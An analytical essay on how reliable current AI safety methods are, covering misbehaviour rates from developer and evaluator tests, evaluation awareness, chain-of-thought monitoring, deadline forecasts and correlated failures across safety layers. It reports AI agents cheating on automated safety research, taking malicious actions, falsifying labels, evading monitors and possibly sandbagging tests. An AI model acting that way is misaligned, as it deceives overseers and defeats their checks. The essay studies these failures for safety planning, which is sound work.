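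Chen and colleagues measured how much additional training can help. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cheating to get a better score. For each kind, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five sets of tests. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

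These failures can remain common even if automated researchers can "reliably" reduce them, as the study's title says. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model originally failed 40 percent of the tests (an invented figure), it would still fail about 30 percent after the least successful training and 1.6 percent after the most successful. The test sets averaged about 200 examples, so even a perfect score on one would only show that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent.

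In the experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. These percentages come from average scores for how bad the behaviour was, so they aren't failure rates, but they show that a leading developer's full training still left a substantial gap.

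The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor, with a second review of each flagged case, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the true rate is higher if the monitor missed any cases. Mostly, the agents reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating.

| What counted as a failure | Model | Failures / tests | Rate | Source |
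|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 or 4 misbehaviour in simulated coding | GPT-6 Astra | 34 / 54,218 | 0.063% | OpenAI |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 / 54,218 | 0.135% | OpenAI |
| Grade 4 misbehaviour in simulated coding | GPT-6 Astra | 0 / 54,218 | 0% (below 0.006%) | OpenAI |
| Malicious actions outside a hacking exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 60 / 499 | 12% | OpenAI |
| Same, with instructions that ruled out the internet | GPT-6 Astra | 2 / 500 | 0.4% | OpenAI |
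| Falsified data labels | GPT-6 Astra | 17 / 10,000 | 0.17% | OpenAI |
| Same, with the harm explained | GPT-6 Astra | 0 / 20,000 | 0% (below 0.015%) | OpenAI |
| Cheating during automated safety research | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 / 1,601 | 2.4% | Chen and colleagues |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent upper limits from the 3/*N* rule.

Rates also vary widely between developers. The safety company Gray Swan runs its own tests on many developers' models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The most resistant model gave way within 15 prompt injection attacks 2.3 percent of the time, and the least resistant did so 94.3 percent of the time. An estimate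 of the imperfect method's reliability therefore has to specify which developer's version it covers.

### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/*N* rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. A small change in the situation can greatly change the failure rate. When AISI changed the instructions for its hacking exercises to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra's failures fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way to most prompt injection attacks within 200 attempts when it used a graphical interface, but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Applying the rule to the coding result alone would have put the attackers' success rate below 1.5 percent.

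The same caution applies to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/*N* rule, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. That improves on the previous model's 5.5 percent, but attackers can keep trying and concentrate on whatever works.

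A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra was not simply behaving well for the test, though a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo found expressed awareness in 41 to 51 percent of its samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra did, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

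Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulations. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the 60 failures would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the results. But it adds that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection.

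Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from weaker detection. Weaker detection could explain the whole fall only if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, which seems unlikely. Still, OpenAI does not treat monitoring as the main protection. It says nothing can substitute for the alignment of the model itself, although it also thinks many highly destructive actions would be obvious to a monitor that saw only the actions.

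Alignment tests seem to be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi relays OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and is better at avoiding chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Thezvi argues that this means developers are falling behind, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing. The scores don't prove this, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from a model that couldn't tell when it was being tested.

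More tests of the same kind may add little assurance if they all share a weakness. Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers' reports suggest, because models probably recognise the tests and could deliberately underperform without anyone noticing. The 3/*N* rule treats 20,000 clean runs as 20,000 separate pieces of evidence, but if the model recognised every run as a test, the runs might show only how it behaves when tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent". It is harder to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than whether it can perform a task.

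Reports of real failures can reveal kinds of failure that no planned test covered. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Calculating an error rate from such reports also requires knowing how many uses went well.

### From failure rates to a reliability figure

The chance of catastrophe depends on both the measured failure rate and how often a serious failure turns into a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Suppose one in a million does, and that the rates from OpenAI's coding simulation hold in real use. Astra's error rate per task is then 0.063 percent of one in a million, or about 6 in 10 billion. Over a billion tasks, its reliability would be 53 percent and Sol's would be 26 percent, so halving the rate of serious failures would roughly double the chance of a good outcome.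 If only one serious failure in a hundred million led to catastrophe, Astra's reliability would be 99.4 percent and Sol's 98.7 percent, so the same improvement would make little difference.

The possibility of a hidden flaw lowers these figures further. If there is a 30 percent chance that Astra has a flaw that the simulation could not reveal and is certain to be fatal, its 53 percent falls to 37 percent and its 99.4 percent falls to 70 percent. A developer with limited time could try to halve either the rate of serious failures or the chance of the hidden flaw. Starting from 37 percent, halving the failure rate helps more, giving 51 percent compared with 45 percent for halving the chance of the flaw. Starting from 70 percent, halving the failure rate adds almost nothing, while halving the chance of the flaw gives 84 percent.

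## Estimating whether the robust method will be ready before the deadline

A robust method could prevent many of these failures, but whether it will be ready in time depends on when researchers finish it and when the deadline falls, and both dates are uncertain.

### A race between two dates

Suppose the deadline is exactly five years away and the robust method depends on a single breakthrough. Researchers are equally likely to make the breakthrough in any year if they haven't made it already, and it takes them ten years on average. (All the numbers in this example are illustrations.) Let *a* now stand for the yearly rate of the breakthrough, which is 0.1. The chance that it comes within *t* years is:

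1 − exp(−*at*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The probability of a breakthrough within five years is 39 percent, even though the average wait is ten years, because a constant rate produces many early breakthroughs and a few very late ones. About half would come within seven years.

Now suppose the deadline is random too. It still comes after five years on average, so its yearly rate, *d*, is 0.2. The robust method is ready if the breakthrough happens first, and the chance of that is:

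*a* / (*a* + *d*)

The deadline is twice as likely as the breakthrough to arrive at any given moment, so the breakthrough has a 33 percent chance of coming first. That is 6 percentage points lower than with a fixed deadline.

Some research takes a long time and doesn't depend on a lucky breakthrough. If the method needs exactly six years of work, it will miss a fixed five-year deadline. With the random deadline, there is a 30 percent chance (exp(−0.2 × 6)) that the deadline comes after the work is finished. The chance is lower if the work takes more than six years.

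Uncertainty about the deadline makes the single breakthrough less likely to arrive in time, but makes the six-year project more likely to be ready. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, which still averages five. The breakthrough has an 18 percent chance of coming within two years and a 55 percent chance of coming within eight, for an average of 37 percent. This is slightly below the 39 percent chance with a fixed five-year deadline, because losing three years lowers the chance more than gaining three years raises it. Later years add less because the breakthrough may already have happened by then. The six-year project has no chance with a two-year deadline and is certain to succeed with an eight-year one, so its chance of being ready is 50 percent. It had no chance with a fixed five-year deadline, so the possibility of an earlier one can't make its chance any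 lower.

Robust methods probably need several results that build on each other. ARC, for example, has to understand networks with learned weights before it can estimate the risk from a real model. The table covers cases where researchers need several breakthroughs in sequence, again with an average total of ten years.

| What the method needs | Readiness, deadline fixed at 5 years | Readiness, random deadline averaging 5 years |
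|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, 10 years on average | 39% | 33% |
| Two breakthroughs, 5 years each on average | 26% | 25% |
| Five breakthroughs, 2 years each on average | 11% | 19% |
| Exactly 6 years of work | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly 4 years of work | 100% | 45% |

The first three rows have the same expected finishing date, but the chance of being ready by the fixed deadline falls from 39 to 11 percent because five breakthroughs in a row are much less likely to come early by luck than one. An estimate of how long the research will take is therefore not enough to estimate readiness, and it helps to know how many separate discoveries are missing. The last row shows that uncertainty can also lower the chance that a slow, predictable project is ready, if it would otherwise have finished in time.

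If the deadline and the date the robust method is finished are independent, the same calculation works for any forecast. For each possible year, we multiply the chance that the deadline falls in that year by the chance that the method is finished by then. Adding up the results gives the chance that the method will be ready in time.

### Counting research instead of years

The deadline depends on how much AI research people do, so safety researchers can bring it closer if their work also helps others build AI. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain proposed a model in which a certain amount of AI research remains before someone can build an AGI, and a certain amount of safety research remains before someone can build a friendly one, meaning one with values that humans would favour. In the model, the AGI will be friendly if the safety research is finished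 first and unfriendly if the AI research is.

The *friendliness ratio* is the remaining safety research divided by the remaining AI research. In Gooen and Shovelain's example, 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of AI research remain, so the ratio is 10. A project's *leakage ratio* is the amount of AI research it produces for each unit of safety research. In this example, a project needs a leakage ratio below 0.1 to do more good than harm. Gooen and Shovelain compare three imaginary projects. A rat simulation yields 6 units of safety research per unit of AI research, so its leakage ratio is 0.17, which is too high. A mathematics paper yields 11 units and a technical advocacy project yields 14, so their leakage ratios are both below 0.1.

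Suppose the rat simulation produces 60 units of safety research and 10 of AI research. That leaves 1,940 units of safety research and 190 of AI research, which raises the friendliness ratio from 10 to 10.2. The safety project has then done harm, because everyone else has to produce slightly more safety research for each unit of AI research.

Passing this test doesn't mean winning the race, however. Gooen and Shovelain also consider a group that takes responsibility for finishing the safety research in time. Suppose the rest of the world produces 20 units of AI research a year and no safety research. AGI is then ten years away, and the group has to produce more than 200 units of safety research a year even if it leaks nothing. Every unit of AI research that it leaks per year raises this requirement by 10. If it manages 220 units a year, it has to leak fewer than 2, a leakage ratio of about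 0.009. That is less than a tenth of what the simple test allows. (The yearly amounts are illustrations.)

The simple test can also be too strict. Suppose the world produces 100 units of safety research and 20 units of AI research a year, and at that pace safety is 20 years away and AGI is 10. The rat simulation saves 0.6 years of safety research and 0.5 years of AI research, which narrows the gap from 10 years to 9.9. Someone hoping for a long stall in AI research should probably welcome the simulation, but someone hoping for faster safety research should not, because the pace needed to finish before AGI rises from 200 to 204 units a year.

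A commenter, jessicat, made the more basic objection that safety may be reducible to an AI problem. Researchers might find a design that would be safe given a good enough AI component. jessicat's example was an early proposal by Christiano that might need only a form of reinforcement learning. Progress in reinforcement learning would then also be progress towards a safe system, so it would be wrong to count it only as leakage. jessicat expected finding such a design to take less work than building AGI.

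Gooen and Shovelain replied that the remaining safety research is then just the work needed to find the design, and that it would be fantastic if this turned out to be easy. This answers the objection to the model, but the danger remains. As jessicat pointed out, the safe design might need more capable AI than an unsafe one does. People could then build an unsafe AGI before they could build a safe one, and somebody would have to develop the extra capabilities in secret. The reply was that such secrets would be the most dangerous of all time and probably couldn't be kept for more than 20 years.

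The objection has become more important since 2015, because developers now hope that AI models will do much of the remaining safety research. A model that can finish that research may also be capable enough to be dangerous.

### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. It estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current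 acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it makes AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Suppose this raises the yearly rate of the deadline by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.34. The effect on readiness depends on how much AI speeds up safety research:

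| Speed-up of safety research | One breakthrough, 10 years on average | Exactly 6 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 13% |
| 1.7 times (same as AI research) | 33% | 30% |
| 3 times | 47% | 51% |

The middle row matches the original figures because multiplying both rates by the same number makes both events happen sooner without changing which is likely to come first. So AI assistance improves the odds that the robust method will be ready in time only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than it speeds up AI research.

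That comparison is right for someone deciding whether AI research should become more automated, but a safety researcher deciding whether to use an existing model should make a different one. The deadline has already moved, and refusing to use the model would not move it back. Using the model can raise readiness from 23 percent to 33 or 47 percent.

Part of the safety work may be hard to speed up, though. Checking is the work that people would least like to leave to AI, and if half of the six-year project consists of checks that people have to do at their own pace, the project will take at least three years even if AI does the other half instantly. The chance of the method being ready in time then can't exceed 36 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each generation of models arrives sooner than the last and leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it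 helps build the next. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

Imperfect methods may benefit from automation earlier than robust ones. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas quickly because each experiment gave them a score. A theory of why a network is safe has no such score. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and 80,000 Hours mentions that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. If ARC can state its missing results as precise mathematical problems, it might benefit from automation as much as anyone.

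### Forecasts of the deadline

Forecasters usually predict milestones rather than the deadline itself, and people disagree about which milestone a safety method has to precede. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, uses three. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is so useful for research that the company would rather lay off its entire research staff than stop using it, even if it could instead have a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

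In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in their forecasts. Their extrapolations for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

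Others expect slightly later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He admits he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

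These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2041. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's August update, Brendan Halstead still gave a 40 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after January 2030 and a 20 percent chance that it would arrive after January 2035. Three months later he and his colleagues all thought that the more advanced superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

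Such a large revision in three months is a reason to trust the new dates less. METR's findings imply that in November AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave that less than a 4 percent chance. Either something very unlikely happened or, more plausibly, the forecasters were too confident. If they still are, the true dates could be either earlier or later than the new forecast.

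In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that they will be later. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's estimate of 1.9 also comes from benchmark scores, so it could exaggerate progress in the same way. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, so he can't rule out that Anthropic is accelerating faster than its competitors.

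These forecasts can be used in the race formula if we assume that the deadline is the arrival of a top-expert-dominating AI and that it comes at a constant rate. A 35 percent chance of arrival between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027 means a yearly rate of about 0.38, and a 65 percent chance means about 0.92. A robust method that needs one breakthrough, which takes ten years on average, would have a 21 percent chance of being ready in time at the lower rate and a 10 percent chance at the higher one. With Fox and Sotala's other numbers and a baseline of zero, the robust method needed a 16 percent chance to be the better choice, so the disagreement within this group would be enough to change which method is better.

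An early deadline also makes the imperfect method less likely to be ready. If that method takes a year on average, its chance of being ready in time is 73 percent at the lower rate and 52 percent at the higher one. With a baseline of zero, the imperfect method is then the better choice if its reliability is more than 29 percent of the robust method's at the lower rate, or more than 19 percent at the higher rate. So an earlier deadline favours the imperfect method, although it makes success less likely with either.

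For slow projects, the chance of a very late deadline matters far more than the most likely date. Under the constant rates above, a six-year project has a 10 percent and a 0.4 percent chance of being ready in time. Halstead's August forecast implied at least a 20 percent chance that even the automated coder would arrive after such a project had finished. Two people could agree that the most likely date is 2028 but differ by a factor of fifty on the chance that a six-year project will be ready in time, and so disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

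### How far alignment research has come

It is harder to forecast when the robust method will be ready than when the deadline will arrive, because nobody can say exactly what a finished solution would look like. McAleese (2022) made one of the few numerical estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve, where "solved" could mean a risk of 1 in 1,000.

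McAleese called these numbers very uncertain. He thought progress might slow once researchers had solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people joined and the AI systems they studied became more like the dangerous ones. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, and added that the average rate of progress is linear even if progress itself is not. That last point doesn't help much, because any finished project has an average rate, and nobody can calculate it before knowing the finishing date. If he was right about the pace, though, five years of research would lower the risk by only 5 points.

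*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with older engineering problems. It estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took 3.3 to 3.7 million. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than rocketry, and that it may be 10 to 20 percent done.

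If 10,000 person-years are 10 to 20 percent of the total, then 40,000 to 90,000 remain. If 3,000 people work on the problem now and their number grows by 25 percent a year (both figures are illustrative), the remaining work would take 6 to 9 years. If the deadline is random and five years away on average, the chance of finishing before it would be 16 to 29 percent. The essay concludes that the field is not on track to finish in time and proposes that it more than double its growth rate. If growth rose from 25 to 60 percent a year, the work would take 4 to 6 years and the chance of finishing in time would be 31 to 43 percent.

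These numbers are very rough. The essay's estimates of past effort come from AI models, and ChatGPT's answers were consistently higher than Claude's for no clear reason. The 10 to 20 percent is a guess about alignment as a whole, so a particular robust method could be much closer to completion or much further away.

Person-years may also be the wrong unit. They make sense if alignment is a large engineering job that becomes steadily more complete. But the essay also discusses the possibility that alignment resembles P versus NP, an open problem about whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, and doubling their number might achieve little if the problem needs an idea that few people can look for. If alignment is similar, most past work on it would have contributed almost nothing to the solution.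 The essay argues that this is a little implausible, because safety in most fields comes from adding many precautions and fixing many small problems. That is true, but it describes imperfect methods better than robust ones. A method such as ARC's seems much more likely to depend on a few difficult ideas, so the breakthrough formula probably suits it better.

If ARC's readiness is 10 percent, as Christiano estimates, the formula implies that the deadline rate is nine times the breakthrough rate. With an average deadline of four years, ARC's breakthrough would take 36 years on average. If the average deadline fell to two years and ARC didn't speed up, its readiness would fall to about 5 percent. Halving the time available roughly halves readiness when readiness is low. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If his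 10 percent doesn't allow for such an early deadline, it is probably too high.

### Planning for an early deadline

Some people argue that researchers should plan for an early deadline even if they think a later one is more likely, because their work matters more if the deadline is early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's work is less likely to duplicate what others would have done anyway. If the deadline is early, the models researchers can study now will also closely resemble the dangerous ones.

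The race formula supports this argument for a single year of work. Suppose the field has a yearly breakthrough rate of 0.1 and one researcher adds 0.001 to it. A year of that researcher's work raises the chance that the method is ready in time by 0.08 percentage points if the deadline is two years away, but by only 0.04 points if it is ten years away, because the field has more time to succeed without the researcher. If these are the only two possible deadlines, the researcher should give the early one more weight when planning if its probability is above about 31 percent.

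The result is different for someone who will keep working until the deadline. Two years of work raise readiness by 0.16 points, and ten years raise it by 0.37, so the researcher contributes more in total if the deadline is late, because they have more time to work. The argument for early deadlines is therefore about how to spend *this* year, and it doesn't imply that most of a researcher's lifetime impact depends on an early deadline.

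The argument also assumes that the work can produce results quickly. A six-year project makes no difference if the deadline is two years away. Someone who has chosen such a project should plan as though the deadline is late, even if they think it will probably be early, because the project can only matter if the deadline is late. The early-deadline argument is therefore mostly a reason to choose quick, imperfect methods in the first place. Researchers who start on a slow method can still change course as time runs out.

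Effort may also count for less if the deadline is early, because that case could be close to hopeless. thezvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Suppose the chance of an early deadline is 60 percent, and a year of work would raise the probability of a good outcome by 0.01 if the deadline is early and by 0.04 if it is late. Planning for the late deadline is then worth more than twice as much (0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, against 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006). Whether early deadlines deserve more weight thus depends on how many useful things people can still do in a year or two. People who think that better monitoring and training could be enough will see many, while those who agree with Yudkowsky that such methods almost never work will see very few.

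Funders have another reason to give weight to late deadlines. An experienced researcher can begin useful work tomorrow, but a funder who wants to spend a large sum well has to find projects and wait for new researchers to learn the field. The funder's money may also grow in the meantime. But money saved for 2035 is useless if the deadline comes in 2028. thezvi rejects plans that need more time than an early deadline would allow, and also plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A funder can avoid both problems by supporting several projects.

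## Using both methods together

Fox and Sotala wanted people to work on safety theory and stopgap measures in parallel. They argued that anyone who thinks their own strategy is impossible should also look for a possible one, if only as a fallback.

### The imperfect method as a fallback

Suppose developers pursue both methods at full strength, use the robust one if it is ready, and otherwise use the imperfect one. With Fox and Sotala's numbers and a baseline of zero, the robust method is ready in 10 percent of futures. In the other 90 percent, the imperfect method has a 16 percent chance of being both ready and effective. The chance of a good outcome is:

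0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244

Using both methods gives a 24.4 percent chance of success, compared with 16 percent for the imperfect method alone and 10 percent for the robust one alone. With a baseline of 30 percent, the chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.34, or about 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for the robust method alone. A funder with a fixed budget would have a lower chance than these figures, because splitting the money makes each method less likely to be ready.

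The calculation also assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently. They may not, since a late deadline gives both more time. At worst, the robust method is ready only in futures where the imperfect one would have worked anyway, and the total is 16 percent, the same as with the imperfect method alone. The total is at most 26 percent, which requires that the two methods never succeed in the same future.

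A fallback is only useful if people find out in time that they need it. A finished method that doesn't work is much harder to spot than an unfinished one, and the first clear sign of failure could be the catastrophe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend keeping some methods in reserve for problems that give a warning. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a kind of training that makes resistance less likely. ARC's work could serve as a backup only if somebody noticed existing methods failing while developers could still switch to it.

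### The imperfect method as a bridge

If the imperfect method can control a dangerous AI system for a few years, researchers can use those years to finish the robust one. The fallback calculation leaves out this possibility because it assigns no value to a robust method that arrives after the deadline.

Suppose the deadline has arrived and the imperfect method is in place. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the robust method arrives, and let *f* now be the yearly rate at which the imperfect method fails catastrophically. If both rates are constant, the chance that the robust method arrives before the imperfect one fails is:

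*a* / (*a* + *f*)

This is the race formula, with the imperfect method's failure in place of the deadline. If *a* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.05 (illustrative figures), the chance is 80 percent.

An imperfect method with this failure rate would be 40 percent reliable over about 18 years, so it could be the one Fox and Sotala had in mind. It is twice as reliable here because it only has to last until the robust method arrives. If it replaces the fallback in the earlier calculation, the chance of a good outcome rises from 24 percent to about 39 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.80).

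The chance that the bridge lasts long enough depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling the speed of the research or halving the failure rate would raise it from 80 percent to 89. But if the robust method is very slow, even a good bridge will probably fail first. Christiano's estimate, combined with an average deadline of four years, implied that ARC's breakthrough would take 36 years on average. If it does, a bridge with a failure rate of 0.05 per year has only a 36 percent chance of lasting long enough.

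Using an imperfect method as a bridge can make a project of known length much more likely to finish in time. A project that needs exactly six years has a 30 percent chance of beating a random deadline that is five years away on average. If researchers started it at the deadline and relied on the imperfect method while they worked, its chance would be 74 percent. So a good imperfect method can be a reason to fund slow work on a robust one.

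The constant failure rate is the weakest assumption, because AI systems will probably become more capable while the imperfect method is in use. If the failure rate is 0.05 per year for the first three years and 0.20 per year after that, the chance that the robust method arrives before the imperfect one fails drops from 80 to 66 percent. If AI assistance also makes the research four times as fast after the third year, the chance returns to 80 percent.

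### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

A developer can also run several safety methods at once, so that a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed together.

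Methods that different teams developed separately can still fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some situations are harder than others for any system. If one method fails, the situation is probably hard, which makes the other method more likely to fail too.

For example, suppose 1 percent of situations are hard, and two layers each fail in 10 percent of the hard situations and never in the others. If the layers fail independently within the hard situations, both fail in 1 percent of them, which is once in 10,000 situations overall. Each layer alone fails once in 1,000 situations, so multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

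The general formula for the chance that both fail is:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' average failure rates, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are their failure rates in a particular situation. The covariance (Cov) measures how much the same situations tend to be hard for both layers. If situations that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails less often than the product *p*₁*p*₂. People rarely know the covariance.

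In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers from two universities each write a program to the same specification for a missile defence system, without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 usable programs, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 predicted by independence. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

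Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two in its group could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because their members shared the geometrical mistake, which voting did little to correct.

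AI models that check other AI models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is unfortunate because people will rely more on AI overseers as mistakes get harder for humans to spot.

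Running several copies of one model helps even less. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each had to interpret a teammate's behaviour. For Claude models, all three were wrong at the same time 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Using different models removed some of this excess, but not the part that came from situations that were hard for all of them.

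### Which safety techniques fail together

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques by asking whether each could fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so combining them may add much less safety than one would expect from three techniques. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were the most expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Its main weakness is that developers may refuse to fund it because it would probably be less capable than its competitors for the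 foreseeable future.

Another reason to work on robust methods is that even one that turns out to have flaws could be valuable as an extra layer of protection, if its flaws differ from those of the less robust methods. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different situations from the rest to one that fails less often but in the same situations.

They also found that debate and representation engineering, which both need moderate resources, are a promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Their only shared weakness is that a model might behave well in training and then apply what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere. But nobody has shown that debate works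 in a leading general-purpose system, or that the two techniques are compatible.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are their own judgments. In their table, they rate the technique of iterated amplification as free of the risk of deception, but in the text they write that it may be prone to it. The ratings only show whether a technique could fail under some condition, so they can't be used to estimate the covariance. They are probably most useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for.

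### One fallible layer and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying is justified. In the early 1990s, one of them helped to assess the safety of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor by itself. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 *demands* (occasions on which it had to act). The second was much simpler and didn't depend on software, so it might have had no design faults.

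Let *p*A be the chance that the fallible layer, A, fails on a random demand, and let *p*B be the simple layer's probability of non-perfection. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
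4. These two events are independent, so the chance is at most *p*A × *p*B.

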